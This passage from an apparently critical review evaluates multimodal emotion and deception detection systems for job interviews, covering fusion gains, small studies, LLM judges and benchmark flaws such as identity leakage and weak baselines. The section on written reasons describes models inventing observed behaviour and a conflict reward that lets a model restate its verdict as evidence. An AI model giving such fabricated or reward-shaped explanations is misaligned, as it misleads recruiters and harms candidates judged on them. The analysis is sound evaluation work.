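Combining all three channels scored 6.7 percentage points higher than words alone on MELD and 8.1 points higher on IEMOCAP. Most of that gain came from the voice. Adding video to words and voice gained only 2.3 points on MELD and 1.4 on IEMOCAP, as expected from a weak channel that partly repeats the others.

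Combining channels helps less when the best single channel is already strong. In *Emotion Recognition in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2025), a model using only words had an F1, averaged across emotions, of 66.1% on MELD and 68.7% on IEMOCAP. Adding voice and picture raised these figures by 1.7 and 3.7 points. On MELD, the word-only model did better than the three-channel system in the table, whose F1 was 64.3%. A developer with limited time might gain more from improving the language model than from adding a camera.

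Words are not always the most accurate channel. *MMED* (2025) tested micro-expression recognition on people the system had not seen in training. The system was right about 78.5% of the time from the picture alone, 75.2% from the sound alone and 81.9% from both, so adding sound to the picture gained 3.4 percentage points.

*Multimodal Emotion Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization and VAD-Aware Audio Modeling* (2026) again found that words were the strongest channel, this time for estimating the intensity of emotional mimicry, and that the visual channel was weak. Joining the channels' features worked better than averaging their separate predictions, perhaps because a plain average gives a weak channel too much influence.

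*REVELIO* (2025) makes an unusually careful statistical comparison, although it concerns mental workload rather than emotion. The researchers compared a combination of bodily signals and eye tracking with the best single signal in 24 pairings of a task and a type of network. The combination did better in 16, but the difference was statistically significant in only four. The average gain in AUC was 0.014. In some tasks, pupil size alone was a good guide, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.86, and the other signals added little.

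These results broadly support the older synthesis. Combining channels usually helps a little, and large gains tend to come from acted material or from systems whose best single channel was poor. MELD and IEMOCAP are both acted, so the modern gains may also be larger than a recruiter would see.

### Many cues to deception or one good one

*Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) examines how well statistical combinations of cues can detect lies. It pools 144 samples with about 9,400 people and 26,866 messages. Nearly half the cues concern what people said, and the rest include visible behaviour, vocal features and general impressions such as nervousness. The study excludes bodily measurements and machine learning, so its result applies to simple statistical combinations, often of cues scored by hand.

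Across studies, the average correlation between lying and the best combination of cues was 0.52. This is too optimistic, because the researchers in each study chose the weight of each cue after learning who had lied. Hartwig and Bond estimated that the same weights would give a correlation of 0.42 on new people, which they converted to an accuracy of 67.86%. The often-quoted figure of 68% comes from this estimate.

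The correction is sensitive to sample size. Their summary table lists an average of about 64 people and 11 cues per sample. With these numbers, their formula gives a correlation of only 0.24, or 60% accuracy. They may have counted messages instead of people, which would make the samples look larger. The 68% is therefore best read as a rough upper estimate for this method.

The strongest single cue did almost as well as all the cues combined. In the 114 samples that reported the necessary figures, its average correlation with lying was 0.43. By the same conversion, that is 68% accuracy, compared with 73% for all the cues together before any correction. The other cues therefore added perhaps five percentage points. Both accuracy figures benefit from hindsight, since nobody knew in advance which cue would be strongest.

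Studies that used many cues detected deception no better than studies that used few, although the number of cues ranged from 2 to 255. Neither the mix of visible, vocal and verbal cues nor the liars' motivation made a significant difference. The correlation was 0.55 when liars had a great deal to lose and 0.54 when they had no special reason to succeed. Hartwig and Bond suggest that pressure affects honest people and liars in much the same way.

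Loconte and colleagues later found a pooled accuracy of 74.4% for text alone, which is higher than Hartwig and Bond's estimate for combinations. However, the two reviews cover very different material, and many of the text models combine hundreds of verbal features.

### Three tests with cameras and microphones

Several teams have reported scores for single channels and for their combination, so the two can be compared. Samuels and colleagues recorded pairs of Swedish speakers in conversation. Şen and colleagues used the courtroom clips described earlier. In *Ensemble Machine Learning Approach to Multimodal Deception Detection*, Adedokun and Ojo (2026) used YouTube videos of criminals, suspects and people whose relatives had been killed or had disappeared.

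| Study | Material | Test | Best single channel | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuels and colleagues | 22 pairs | Each pair held out in turn | 68% (both speakers' voices) | 77% |
| Şen and colleagues, face coded by hand | 59 people | Each person held out in turn | 80.8% (face) | 83.1% |
| Şen and colleagues, fully automatic | 59 people | Each person held out in turn | 71.8% (words) | 72.9% |
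| Adedokun and Ojo | 80 people, 3,340 video frames | No separation of people described | 84.1% (face) | 89.8% |

The Swedish study looks the most encouraging, but it had only 22 speakers, ten of whom were lying. Each speaker completed seven sentences for a partner, such as one about a cherished memory, either truthfully or with made-up answers prepared in advance. The partner asked questions, and the conversation lasted about 15 minutes. The system used facial movements, gaze and the sound of the voice, but not the words themselves.

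The speaker's face alone gave an accuracy of 36% to 41%, worse than guessing, and both people's faces gave at most 55%. Early fusion reached at most 64%, the same as the speaker's voice alone. Late fusion of the speaker's face with both voices reached 77%, or 17 correct pairs, compared with 15 for the voices alone.

The paper's abstract instead gives 71% as the best result and attributes it to late fusion of both channels and both speakers, but that combination scored 50% in the results table. The table lists 24 machine results. If all 24 systems had been guessing independently, the best would have reached 77% almost one time in five. The systems shared data and were not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how easily a good score can arise by chance when many systems are tested.

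Samuels and colleagues stress that their best system, which identified five of the ten liars, falsely accused none of the 12 truth-tellers. With so few truth-tellers, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 22%. At that rate, a company that interviews thousands of people could falsely accuse hundreds of them.

In the trial videos, accuracy depended heavily on who measured the face. When human coders recorded facial displays such as scowls and raised eyebrows, a network using only those displays classified 80.8% of people correctly. Accuracy was 71.2% with pitch variability alone and 64.4% with words alone. Adding pitch and pause length to the facial displays raised accuracy to 83.1%, a gain of little more than one person out of 59. Adding word categories as well lowered it to 75.1%, probably because the network had dozens of extra measurements for so few people and learned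 patterns that did not hold for people outside its training data.

Late fusion reached 84.2% on the same material, but the researchers chose its weighting using the test results. They acknowledge this and use 83.1% as their main figure. Some of the trials were also famous, so the people who coded the faces may have known the verdicts, which could have influenced their coding.

Software could not reproduce the human coders' results. Automatically measured action units gave 61.6% accuracy, barely above the 59.3% that a system would get by calling everyone truthful. Voice alone gave 63.3% and words alone 71.8%. Early fusion of all three channels did worse than words alone, at 70.1%. Late fusion reached 72.9%, but its 1.1-point gain over words alone is equivalent to less than one more person classified correctly.

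Surprisingly, the same type of network did better with error-filled automatic transcripts than with accurate human ones, on which it scored only 63.3%. The automatic transcripts included the questioner's speech, so a system may have learned to recognise the questions that defendants face, one of the shortcuts mentioned earlier.

Şen and colleagues also asked three people to judge the clips. Their average accuracy was 64.1% from transcripts, 69.2% from sound, 69.2% from silent video and 71.8% from video with sound, so people also gained only a few points from combining channels. But every individual score is a multiple of one-thirteenth, which suggests that the figures may cover only 13 of the 59 people. If so, the claim that the automatic system beat the human average, by 72.9% to 71.8%, is very weak.

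Adedokun and Ojo report the highest accuracy, 89.8%, from a model that combined the scores of two others. One used the action units in single video frames and reached 84.1%, and the other used word categories in the transcripts and reached 81.7%. A closely related paper, *Development of an Enhanced Machine Learning Model for Deception Detection* (Adedokun and Ojo, 2026), describes filmed interviews of the same kind but joins the facial and verbal features before classification. This approach reached 88% on 3,720 samples, using an 80:20 split and tenfold cross-validation.

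The number of samples is misleading because the 3,340 frames come from 80 people, or about 42 frames each. If the researchers divided the frames at random, roughly 33 frames of each person would be in the training data and the rest in the test data. A system could then score well by recognising someone's face shape or habitual expression and matching it to that person's label as a liar or truth-teller. Combining face and words would make people easier to recognise, so accuracy would rise even if neither channel contained any sign of lying. Adedokun and Ojo describe no step to prevent this. They also don't explain, in their account of the data, how they established who was lying.

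The other two teams avoided this problem by testing only on people who were not in the training data, but those people still came from the same courtroom collection or laboratory as the training subjects. Accuracy often falls further on a different collection of recordings.

None of these studies is large enough to measure a modest gain. Suppose a combination corrects the best channel's mistake for 9% of people but introduces a new mistake for 6%. A study would need about 1,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that net gain of three percentage points at the usual significance level. Until someone runs such a test, a developer who offers a three-channel lie detector should be able to show how its accuracy compares with that of the words alone, using the same people for both and none from the training data.

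## Asking a multimodal language model to judge

Developers must train a fusion system separately for each task. A multimodal language model has already learned from huge amounts of text, pictures and sound, so developers can give it a recording and ask in plain language what the speaker feels or whether she is lying. It can also give reasons for its answer, which a recruiter may find more convincing than a number alone.

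### From a recording to a written answer

Suppose a recruiter uploads a video of the candidate's ten-second answer about her last job. The software first picks some still pictures, or frames, from the video. A network called an encoder turns each frame into lists of numbers, and another encoder does the same for the sound. A smaller network, the adapter, converts these numbers into the form that the language model uses for words. The model then processes the frames, the sound, the transcript and the developer's instructions as one sequence, and writes its answer a piece of a word at a time.

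A classifier trained for the task has a fixed set of outputs, such as truthful and deceptive, and learns from labelled recordings which measurements separate them. A language model that has not been trained for the task relies on general associations between behaviour and words like "nervous" or "dishonest", and its answer can change with the wording of the instructions. Developers can put a few labelled examples in the instructions or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled recordings.

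Language models often process very few frames of a video. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) tested one model designed for two frames a second and another designed for 16 frames per video in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. With so few frames, a model misses most micro-expressions and can't count blinks or time a frown. Some developers, including the winner of one deception challenge, avoid the problem by measuring the face with other software and giving the language model the results as text.

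### Describing emotions in any words

*Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 332 short clips from Chinese television dramas, films and interviews. The models could describe a person's emotions in any words instead of choosing from a fixed list. The reference labels contain 248 different terms, with an average of 3.3 per clip.

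In the main design, a video model and an audio model each generate notes on emotional clues, and a text model combines the notes with the subtitles. Another language model groups synonyms before scoring, so "furious" counts as "angry". If the reference labels are angry, suspicious and tired, and the system answers "furious" and "amused", its precision is one in two and its recall is one in three. The table gives averages over five video models.

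| Channels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 57.8% | 52.3% | 55.0% |
| Video | 59.5% | 55.8% | 57.6% |
| Sound | 48.1% | 46.3% | 47.2% |
| Words and video | 60.2% | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Words and sound | 58.4% | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Video and sound | 58.8% | 53.6% | 56.1% |
| All three | 60.7% | 61.4% | 61.0% |

All three channels together scored 3.4 points higher than video alone. Nearly all of this gain was in recall, so the extra channels mainly helped the system name more of the emotions. The gain is a little surprising because no pair of channels did better than video alone.

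The choice of video model mattered more than the number of channels. The score was 66.3% with GPT-4o-mini as the video model and the same text and audio models. Most of the people in these clips are actors, and the labels record perceived emotion, so even a high score would not show that a model can identify what a job candidate feels.

### When words and tone disagree

People often say one thing in a tone that suggests another. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) measured this mismatch between words and tone and tested whether it leads models to misread emotions. They used 1,287 acted sentences, 2,074 lines from *Friends*, and 4,211 clips of people giving opinions in online videos.

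The researchers placed the words and voice of each utterance separately on three scales: how pleasant, how aroused and how much in control the speaker seemed. They averaged ratings from a published dictionary for the words and used a trained network for the voice. The distance between the two positions gave a conflict score, which had a correlation of 0.65 with human judgements on the acted sentences. People also find this conflict hard to judge, and the two raters agreed only moderately.

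GPT-audio, an OpenAI model that accepts sound, made more mistakes when words and tone conflicted. After adjustment for the true emotion, clip length and other differences, an increase of one standard deviation in the conflict score raised the odds of an error by 25% on the acted sentences, 20% on the online videos and 15% on *Friends*. These effects are modest. On *Friends*, where the model was wrong about 44% of the time, a 15% increase in the odds would raise the error rate to about 47%.

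Jing and Laban trained three simple classifiers on the six numbers behind the conflict score, three for the words and three for the voice. On the acted sentences, the classifiers were right 85% to 96% of the time and, unlike the language models, did better when the words and voice conflicted. This suggests that conflict can be informative, but that the language models combine the two channels badly.

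The comparison is not quite fair, however. The classifiers had been trained on this collection, in which actors read from a fixed set of sentences, each written for one emotion. They may have been able to identify the sentence, and therefore the emotion, from the three word-based numbers alone. The language models received the recording itself and had not been trained on the collection.

The harm from conflict is also less certain than the three percentages suggest. Only GPT-audio showed a statistically significant effect on all three collections. On the online videos, conflict predicted GPT-audio's errors just as well when the model had only the transcript, with a 22% increase in the odds of an error. Tone can't confuse a model that receives no sound, so the words in those clips may have been harder to judge. On *Friends*, the effect disappeared when Jing and Laban measured the voice with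 a different network.

### Lies in transcripts and on video

Miah and colleagues tested language models on courtroom clips from Real-life Trial, laboratory clips from MU3D and written hotel reviews. They compared the models with smaller networks trained only to detect deception. The table gives some of the accuracies. Guessing would score about 50% on each collection.

| System | Input | Courtroom | Laboratory | Reviews |
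|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with labelled examples | Words | 79.6% | 55.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | Words | 69.6% | 57.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | Words | 75.2% | 66.6% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, no training | Video | 51.2% | 50.3% | – |
| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned | Video | 57.9% | 52.2% | – |
| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned | Words and video | 71.9% | 56.3% | – |
| Small trained network | Video | 82.1% | 54.1% | – |
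| Small trained network | All three | 83.5% | 60.4% | – |

The fine-tuned text models did very well on the reviews, where they may only have been distinguishing paid writers from real guests. On speech, their accuracy ranged from 58% to 75%. The video model performed close to chance without training and only slightly better with it, and most of its accuracy came from the words.

The small network may have scored 82% on courtroom video by recognising people rather than detecting lies. Like Adedokun and Ojo, Miah and colleagues describe no step to stop clips of the same person appearing in both the training and test data. Recognising people would not help on MU3D, where everyone told as many truths as lies, and there the same network scored only 54.1%. Miah and colleagues attribute the gap between the network and the language models on courtroom video to small facial and body movements, which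 they think the speakers in MU3D could hide because their lies were scripted.

GPT-4o's 79.6% in court may also be too high, because a model trained on news reports may know the verdicts of the famous trials.

Group conversation is harder still. In *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used recordings of the party game Werewolf, in which players lie about their secret roles. They asked twelve models to label each remark as true, false or neutral, where neutral covers questions, opinions and guesses. The correct labels are unusually dependable because the rules and the recorded moves show whether a factual claim is false.

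Most remarks were neutral, and the models chose that label too often. In one set of games, GPT-4o labelled 74.0% of all remarks correctly, but only 27.6% of those that were true or false. On the true or false remarks, GPT-5 mini scored 10.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.0%. The highest score, 68.5%, came from a small Llama model that identified none of the lies.

Kang and colleagues then changed what GPT-4o-mini received. Its accuracy on true and false remarks fell from 39.4% to 13.4% without the earlier conversation. Adding one picture made almost no difference. Asking the model to describe the speaker's face before judging lowered accuracy to 32.3%, and asking it to describe the body or the voice lowered it slightly. Only a running record of what each player knew and had said helped, raising accuracy to 41.7%. The percentages imply only about 127 such remarks, so this gain is about three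 remarks, but removing the conversation clearly mattered.

### Six ways of handling the truth

A person can mislead without saying anything false. In *What People Choose Not to Say*, Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the categories of truth and lie with six strategies in a dataset called InfoCon. The table gives an example of each strategy, using a candidate whose employer dismissed her after a complaint. It also shows Qwen3-Omni's F1 score for each strategy before and after fine-tuning. Qwen3-Omni is an open model that takes video and sound.

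| Strategy | Example | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | She explains the dismissal and the complaint | 19.1% | 63.1% |
| Selective withholding | She mentions the dismissal but not the complaint | 32.0% | 25.7% |
| Inadvertent leakage | She lets the complaint slip while discussing something else | 9.2% | 0% |
| Fabrication | She says she resigned to travel | 15.7% | 29.1% |
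| Evasion | She talks about the new job instead | 33.4% | 65.7% |
| Defensive counterclaim | Asked about the complaint, she insists there was none | 32.0% | 52.3% |

InfoCon contains 29,480 clips of up to 12 seconds, taken from 15 films and 151 sets of Werewolf recordings. Language models labelled them using the full video and other evidence, such as the screenplay or the players' secret roles. Two graduate students relabelled 100 clips using the same evidence, and agreed with the dataset's labels 86% of the time and with each other 83%. The models under test received only the clip.

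Bian and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for the six strategies, so rare strategies count as much as common ones. The best model without fine-tuning scored 0.239. Choosing at random would score about 0.15 on these test clips, so that model had learned very little useful for this task. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-Omni's score from 0.236 to 0.393.

The improvement was uneven. The tuned model caught only 29% of fabrications, and only 30% of the clips it labelled as fabrications actually were. It became worse at recognising withholding, and it never recognised a leak.

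Some of the improvement may also come from telling films apart from games. Full disclosure makes up 59% of the film clips but only 10% of the game clips, while evasion makes up 4% of the film clips and 42% of the game clips. Bian and colleagues also grouped the first three strategies in the table as consistent with the truth and the other three as inconsistent. The tuned model was right 73.0% of the time on this simpler task. Labeling every film clip consistent and every game clip inconsistent would be right about 74% of the time if the test clips had the same mix as the whole dataset.

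The courtroom clips offer a partial check, because they come from neither films nor games. Training on InfoCon, without any courtroom material, raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on them from 52.9% to 62.0%, or 11 more clips out of 121. Training on both InfoCon and courtroom clips gave 68.6%, compared with 63.6% for courtroom clips alone. What the model learned from InfoCon apparently helped with the courtroom clips, but the test is small, and 62% accuracy is still too low to justify accusing anyone.

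### Conflict as a sign of lying

ThinkDeception, the system built by Song and colleagues, assumes that liars can't control their words, face and voice all at once, so the three will not fit together. The model has to write out a summary of the words, a description of the face, a description of the voice and then any conflict it finds between them before giving a verdict.

Song and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model on written examples of this reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers for each clip and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer scores points for following the format, reaching the correct verdict, and describing the face and voice in ways that match separate software measurements.

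Another reward gives the model a point for discussing conflict between channels when the clip is deceptive and deducts a point for discussing it when the clip is truthful. The model also loses a point if it doesn't mention conflict when a deceptive clip shows no clear sign in any one channel. This reward is based on the clip's label, without any check that the channels actually conflict. A model can therefore learn to write about conflict whenever it is about to answer "deceptive", and a reviewer may mistake this restatement of the verdict for evidence.

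Fine-tuning and simple rewards for format and correct verdicts raised average accuracy over four datasets from 49.2% to 67.4%, and the full system reached 73.8%. Removing the conflict reward lowered the average to 70.9% but raised accuracy on Box of Lies from 69.4% to 71.1%. Always answering "lie" would score 82% on that dataset, higher than the system scored with or without the conflict reward.

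The work by Jing and Laban gives two reasons to doubt that conflict is a good sign of lying. The first is that conflict is common. Their accuracy figures for matching and conflicting speech imply that about 35% of the *Friends* lines and 40% of the acted test sentences counted as conflicting. Nobody chose this material to study lying, and much of the conflict probably comes from sarcasm, politeness or mixed feelings.

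A candidate may likewise say "I loved working there" in a flat voice because this is her fourth interview of the day. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are lies, and that 50% of lies and 35% of honest answers contain such a conflict. A system that flagged every conflict would flag 10 lies and 28 honest answers. The 50% is only a guess, but conflicts would have to be far rarer in honest answers to be useful for detecting lies on their own.

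The other reason is that GPT-audio made more errors on conflicting speech, so a system that relies on conflict may depend most on the answers it reads least accurately. This is weaker evidence, because Jing and Laban studied emotion in words and voice, not the face, and used models with no special training. Their classifiers did benefit from conflict. A trained system might too, but its developers would have to show that it can distinguish a liar's conflict from an honest person's.

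### Whether the written reasons are real

A model's written reason for its verdict is useful only if the behaviour it describes happened and affected the verdict. In an example from Miah and colleagues, a video model described a woman as calm, with "minimal hand gestures", but human annotators had recorded complex hand movements, raised eyebrows and repeated nods in the same clip. The description sounds careful, so a recruiter who hadn't watched the video would have no reason to doubt it.

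A model can correctly identify a statement as vague but wrongly classify it as a lie. Llama 3.1 classified 16 statements in the laboratory clips as lies on the grounds that they were vague, but 11 of them were true. In one, the speaker said they had stopped seeing someone because of "that whole reason" without explaining what it was, and people often leave such things unexplained in conversation.

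In these tests, the models gave their verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the verdict. Miah and colleagues chose this order because it worked better than asking for the reasoning first. On the courtroom clips, asking for reasons at all lowered every model's accuracy.

*DecepGPT* describes a system that reports what it found in the video and sound before giving its reasoning and verdict, to make its reasons easier to check. GPT-4o and another model drafted the training examples, and people corrected invented details. The researchers compared 100 of the finished system's reports with the original videos, checking whether each report invented or misdescribed behaviour and whether its reasoning was coherent and used both video and sound. They also show a case in which invented cues led to an unreliable explanation.

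The fixed format makes such errors easier to find, but someone still has to watch the video. Automatic measures of quality are a poor substitute, because a model can evidently learn to write a convincing report without learning to detect lies. On a common measure of similarity to the reference reports, *DecepGPT* scored 0.812 and a fine-tuned Qwen model scored 0.804, but *DecepGPT* judged 73.2% of the DOLOS game-show clips correctly and the Qwen model only 46.1%.

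Confirming that the behaviour occurred also doesn't show that it affected the verdict. A developer could test this by editing the recording, for example by shortening the pause that the report mentions. If the verdict and the model's confidence stay the same, the pause probably wasn't the reason.

### Larger and newer models

None of these seven studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Most used small open models, and the larger commercial ones they tested are now old. Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same instructions as their other untuned models, and its accuracy ranged from 39.5% on the courtroom clips to 56.5% on simulated interviews. GPT-4o did somewhat better with video in the tests reported in *DecepGPT*, scoring 66.4% on DOLOS and 54.1% on MU3D.

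Newer models may well do better, particularly if they can process more frames and longer conversations. But some clips don't contain enough information to determine the correct label. In one InfoCon example, from the 1935 film *Becky Sharp*, a woman tells a man that she has something to sell that will interest him. The correct label is selective withholding, because she is hiding what the item is. Bian and colleagues could establish that only from the literary source, so a better model given the same 11 seconds of film would still have to guess. The rest of the story could help it, just as a job candidate's CV and earlier answers could help a model assess her more than a closer view of her face would.

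## Testing on people and settings the system has not seen

Employers will use an interview system on people and in rooms that its developers never recorded. Test results can predict how well the system will do there only if the test recordings also have new people and settings. A developer should therefore split the recordings so that no person or source appears in both the training and test data, compare the system with a constant guess and with face, voice and words each used alone, and then test it on another dataset. The developer should also count errors separately for each group of people and stop changing the system before new interviews arrive. Skipping any of these steps can make the system look better than it is.

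### Dividing recordings by person and by source

Splitting clips at random into training and test sets may let a system score well by recognising people, as with the video frames used by Adedokun and Ojo. Suppose a dataset has ten clips from each of 100 people, half of whom lie in every clip and half of whom never lie. A system that only recognises faces would score close to 100% if the developer split the clips at random, but about 50% if the developer kept all of each person's clips in the same set.

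Testing a system on different people from those it was trained on isn't enough when liars and truth-tellers come from different sources. Lin and colleagues, who organised the 2025 deception competition, say the sources of the Real-life Trial clips include the Jodi Arias trial, defendants' statements from television crime programmes, and testimony from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. The dataset counts exonerated people's statements as truthful, so a system could learn to recognise the look of the exoneration videos and label everyone in them truthful. To rule this out, a developer has to hold back whole trials and programmes for the test.

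The speaker's sex could be another shortcut. The clips show 21 women and 35 men. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 of the women and 10 of the men were liars. A system that called every woman a liar and every man honest would be right about 40 of the 56 people, or 71%. Testing on new people from the same dataset would not expose this, because the women would still be liars more often than the men. A developer can check for such shortcuts by training a simple model on sex alone, or on the background with the speaker blanked out. If that model predicts the labels well, a high score on the dataset is poor evidence that a system detects lies.

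The system in *DecepGPT* reached 87.8% on the courtroom clips but only 61% to 73% on two laboratory datasets and a game show. Lies may be easier to detect when speakers have a lot to lose, but shortcuts could produce the same gap. Testing on clips from other courts, with a different mix of sources, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Pooling datasets can give a network new shortcuts. A different Lin and colleagues, whose system came second in the 2025 competition, compared audio from several deception datasets and found that each formed an almost completely separate cluster, so software can easily identify which dataset a recording came from. This matters when the datasets contain different shares of lies. The four training datasets of the 2026 competition hold 1,815 clips, and 69% of them are lies, almost entirely because of Box of Lies. A network trained on all four can learn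 to answer "lie" whenever it detects the Box of Lies television studio. It would be correct on 82% of those clips without learning anything useful for an office.

### Comparing with a constant guess and with single channels

A developer should next work out what a system would score by giving everyone the same answer. *DecepGPT* introduces T4-Deception, a dataset of 1,695 clips from the American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of the television game *To Tell the Truth*, in which three contestants claim the same identity and two of them are lying. Always answering "lie" would be right on about 66.7% of the clips. The paper's system averaged 62.6% when its developers trained and tested it within each country, which is better than random guessing but worse than always answering "lie".

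This comparison assumes that the test clips had the same two-to-one mix as the whole dataset. The American and German F1 scores are hard to reconcile with that mix, so the true benchmark may be lower. Publishing the number of lies and truths in each test would settle the question.

The developer should also test each channel alone, because a three-channel system may be hardly more accurate than one that uses only the words, as in the automatic courtroom test by Şen and colleagues. The single-channel systems need as much tuning as the combined system. Otherwise, part of the combined system's gain may come from the extra tuning.

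DecepBench makes this comparison easier for the game-show dataset DOLOS. Braverman and colleagues added a transcript and features that psychologists have linked to lying to each clip. They then examined how relevant each cue was to the models' verdicts, which could reveal, for example, that a model relies mostly on one doubtful cue. They report better performance with these additions, but all the clips come from one British comedy show, so the improvement may not hold in other settings.

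### Testing on another dataset

A cross-dataset test changes the people, rooms, cameras and reasons for lying all at once. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, trained systems on one or more public datasets and tested them on another. They tried several ways of measuring the face and voice and six ways of combining the measurements. The best average accuracy was 58.6% after training on one dataset and 59.1% after training on several.

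They also tried mixing the datasets during training, alternating between them or using them one after another. A method that favoured network changes that helped across datasets raised the best average to only 59.7%, so more varied training data helped very little. These are the best results from many combinations, so a system chosen in advance would probably do slightly worse.

Newer systems still lose accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. The table gives results from *DecepGPT* for its own system and for PECL, an earlier network that combines face and voice. "Same" means training on other clips from the test dataset, and "others" means training only on the other two datasets.

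| Test dataset | Constant guess | PECL, same | PECL, others | *DecepGPT*, same | *DecepGPT*, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOLOS | 53.7% | 64.8% | 54.5% | 73.2% | 63.5% |
| Bag-of-Lies | 50.2% | 59.5% | 51.3% | 63.5% | 59.6% |
| MU3D | 50.0% | 55.3% | 55.4% | 61.3% | 57.2% |

The newer system's average fell from 66.0% to 60.1%, and its advantage over the constant guess shrank by about two-fifths. Part of the fall on DOLOS may come from less training material, because the other two datasets contain only 645 clips. A lack of training material can't explain the fall on Bag-of-Lies, because the other datasets supplied far more clips than Bag-of-Lies itself could.

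PECL's results also show that a system can fail despite a high F1. On DOLOS, after training on the other datasets, it had an F1 of 69.6%, higher than the newer system's 61.8%. But its F1 and accuracy were almost exactly what calling every DOLOS clip a lie would give (69.9% and 53.7%), so it had probably learned to answer "lie" nearly every time.

Loconte and colleagues estimated a similar but smaller loss for text. None of these tests used real job interviews, which may differ from a game show or laboratory more than those two settings differ from each other.

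### Counting errors in each group

An overall score can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 1,000 honest people take an interview and 50 of them stammer. If the system wrongly flags 10% of the fluent speakers and half of those who stammer, its overall false-alarm rate is only 12%.

Accuracy for each group isn't enough either, because it doesn't show which kinds of error the system makes. On T4-Deception, the system classified 64.7% of the American clips and 61.1% of the German ones correctly. But its F1 was 73.3% for the Americans and 53.3% for the Germans, so it apparently made different kinds of error in the two countries. The false-alarm rate for each country would show how often the system judged honest contestants to be lying.

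The groups must also be large enough. The dataset has only 51 Bulgarian clips, so the 95% interval for the system's 61.5% accuracy on them is roughly 48% to 75%. Still, the results suggest that the system learned patterns partly specific to each country. When the developers trained it on clips from one country and tested it on clips from another, average accuracy fell to 57.7%, even though the contestants were playing the same game.

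### Freezing the system

Every time a developer changes a system after seeing its test score, the test becomes part of the training. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on the same 100 clips, and each version would be right 55% of the time in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 64% on average, by luck. It would score about 55% on new clips.

Before the final test, the developer should therefore freeze everything that can affect a verdict, including the network, the software that measures the face, the threshold and any instructions to a language model. If the language model belongs to another company, the developer also needs a version that the company won't update during the test. Recording the final interviews after this point also ensures that the language model's training data doesn't include them or news coverage of them.

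### The 2025 competition

The Subtle Visual Computing (SVC) workshops have held two public competitions on deception detection across datasets. For the first, Lin and colleagues chose Real-life Trial, Bag-of-Lies and MU3D as training data. They supplied facial measurements, emotion estimates and images of the sound. Teams that wanted the original recordings had to request them from the datasets' compilers. Twenty-one teams submitted final results.

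The first stage used Box of Lies as the test. The runner-up's best score in this stage was 63.4%. All the first-stage scores in the runner-up's paper are multiples of 1/101, which suggests that the organisers used only 101 clips. Always answering "lie" would score 82% on the full dataset, but the 101 clips may have had a different share of lies, so 82% is not a reliable baseline for the first-stage scores.

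According to the runner-up team, Lin and colleagues, the organisers took the other clips used for the final ranking from the test portions of DOLOS and MDPE, and the team trained its second-stage system on other material from the same two datasets. For this team, at least, the ranking did not test its system in an unfamiliar setting.

The published scores are consistent with a test set of 599 clips. Using that total and each team's accuracy and F1, we can calculate how many clips the team classified correctly in each class. The target class is the one for which F1 is calculated.

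| Place | Accuracy | F1 | Correct in target class | Correct in other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.4% | 43.9% | 88 | 286 |
| 2 | 60.4% | 57.0% | 157 | 205 |
| 3 | 58.9% | 45.3% | 102 | 251 |

The runner-up correctly identified 157 clips in the target class, so that class had at least 157 clips. The other class could have had anywhere from 286 to 442 of the 599 clips. If it had 375, always guessing that class would have scored 62.6% and won the competition. We can't tell from the published results whether any team did better than always guessing the same class.

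The runner-up's method also made the test easier than a real interview would be. During training, the team used the test clips, without their labels, to make the network's representations of training and test material more alike. It also trained the network to produce representations that a second network could not identify as coming from one set or the other. An employer could use its earlier interviews to adapt a system in this way, but could not adapt it to a new candidate before the interview.

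This adaptation raised accuracy from 54.9% to 60.4%. The gain depended on how strongly the team weighted each part of the training, and some settings scored no better than the system without adaptation. The ranked entry used the setting with the highest test accuracy. If the team chose it for that reason, some of the 5.5-point gain is probably luck. The team had time to try different versions, because the final stage ran from 16 to 31 May, according to SVC.

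### The 2026 competition

For the second competition, Zhu and colleagues added Box of Lies to the training datasets and used 382 DOLOS clips for the first stage. They required teams to submit their code and trained models so that the organisers could reproduce the results. The winner of the eighteen teams had an accuracy of 71.4% and an F1 of 63.9%. The next two teams had accuracies of 57.6% and 57.2%, but F1 scores of only 7.7% and 11.3%.

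Such a low F1 usually means that a system almost never gives one of the two answers correctly. For every 100 clips, the second-placed system made 42.4 errors. If x is the number of target-class clips it identified correctly, then:

F1 = 2x ÷ (2x + 42.4) = 0.077

This gives an x of about 1.8. The system's other 55.8 correct answers all came from the other class. The simplest explanation is that it assigned nearly everyone to that class. The third-placed system identified about 2.7 target-class clips in every 100, so it probably did much the same.

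The competition report doesn't make clear whether these systems labelled nearly everyone honest or nearly everyone a liar. It defines a correctly detected lie as a true positive, which would make lies the target class, but it also gives truthful clips the label 1, which standard software usually treats as the target. Lies made up 69% of the training material, which could have led a system to answer "lie" by default. For an employer, such a system would either be useless or flag almost every candidate as a liar.

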